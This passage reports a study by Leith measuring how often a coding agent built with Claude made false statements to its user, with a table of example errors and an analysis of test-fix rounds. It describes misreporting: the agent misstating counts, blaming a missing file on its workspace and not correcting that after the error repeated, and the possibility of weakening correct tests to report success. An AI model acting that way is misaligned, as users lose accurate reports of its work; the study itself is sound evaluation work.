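Measuring how often agents make false statements requires checking a broad sample of their statements, including those that caused no trouble. Leith did this in September 2026 for the tool described earlier, whose code and tests all came from Claude, and found errors in more than a fifth of the agent's responses. An AI model first split the responses into 9,967 short statements. Leith kept those that appeared in a closing paragraph, a bold takeaway or a summary table, because users probably pay most attention to these parts. For a sample of the remaining statements, software gathered evidence by running code and searching the project's files, and two AI models judged each statement against that evidence.

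The models checked simple factual claims against the code as it was when the agent wrote them. They checked diagnoses against later events, mainly whether fixing the supposed cause solved the problem.

Some of the errors were surprisingly basic:

| What the agent told the user | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Four functions ran "millions of times" | Its own count, made 33 seconds earlier, put the busiest at 296,681 |
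| The user could not find a file because it was in the agent's separate workspace | The file did not exist anywhere, because every attempt to create it had failed |
| Raising a certain limit would recover some missing values | Tests at three settings recovered none, and the real cause was a different bug |

The missing-file incident is the closest of these to what happened at Replit, because the agent was wrong about the results of its own work. It soon ran the same command as the user and got the same "file not found" error, but it didn't correct its explanation. The claim about the limit did no damage because the user asked for a test before deciding.

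Leith's categories do not separate reports about the agent's own work from statements about existing code. The nearest category is single facts, such as test results, and about one in 18 of these facts was wrong. The study also weights all errors equally, so a misstated count matters as much as a false report that all the tests passed.

A report that the tests pass can be true and still leave out errors the agent made and fixed along the way. Leith searched the session records for cases where a test failed, the agent edited something, and the test then passed, excluding those where the agent had broken the code on purpose to see whether the tests would fail. In 15 of 105 rounds of code writing (14.3%), the tests caught a real error before the agent committed its work. With so few rounds, the uncertainty range is about 9% to 22%.

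Only four of the 15 errors were in the tool's own code. Eight were in newly written tests, and three were in existing tests that the agent had forgotten to update after a correct change. An agent can make a failing test pass by changing either the code or the test, and a user who sees only the final result can't tell which it changed. Changing the test was right in the 11 cases where the test was wrong, but an agent that weakened a correct test would report the same success. The 14.3% excludes any errors that the tests missed, and the agent had written those tests itself.

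All of these figures come from one project with one user. The material was unusually obscure, but the project had 1,467 tests, and nearly a fifth of the user's instructions involved reviewing or testing something. An agent doing routine work for a less careful user could have a higher or lower error rate. Leith did not measure how often the user believed a false statement, so the error rate doesn't show how often errors caused harm.

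Checking reports in this way requires the full record of each session. Claude's coding software deletes these records after 30 days by default, and Leith lost some before discovering this.
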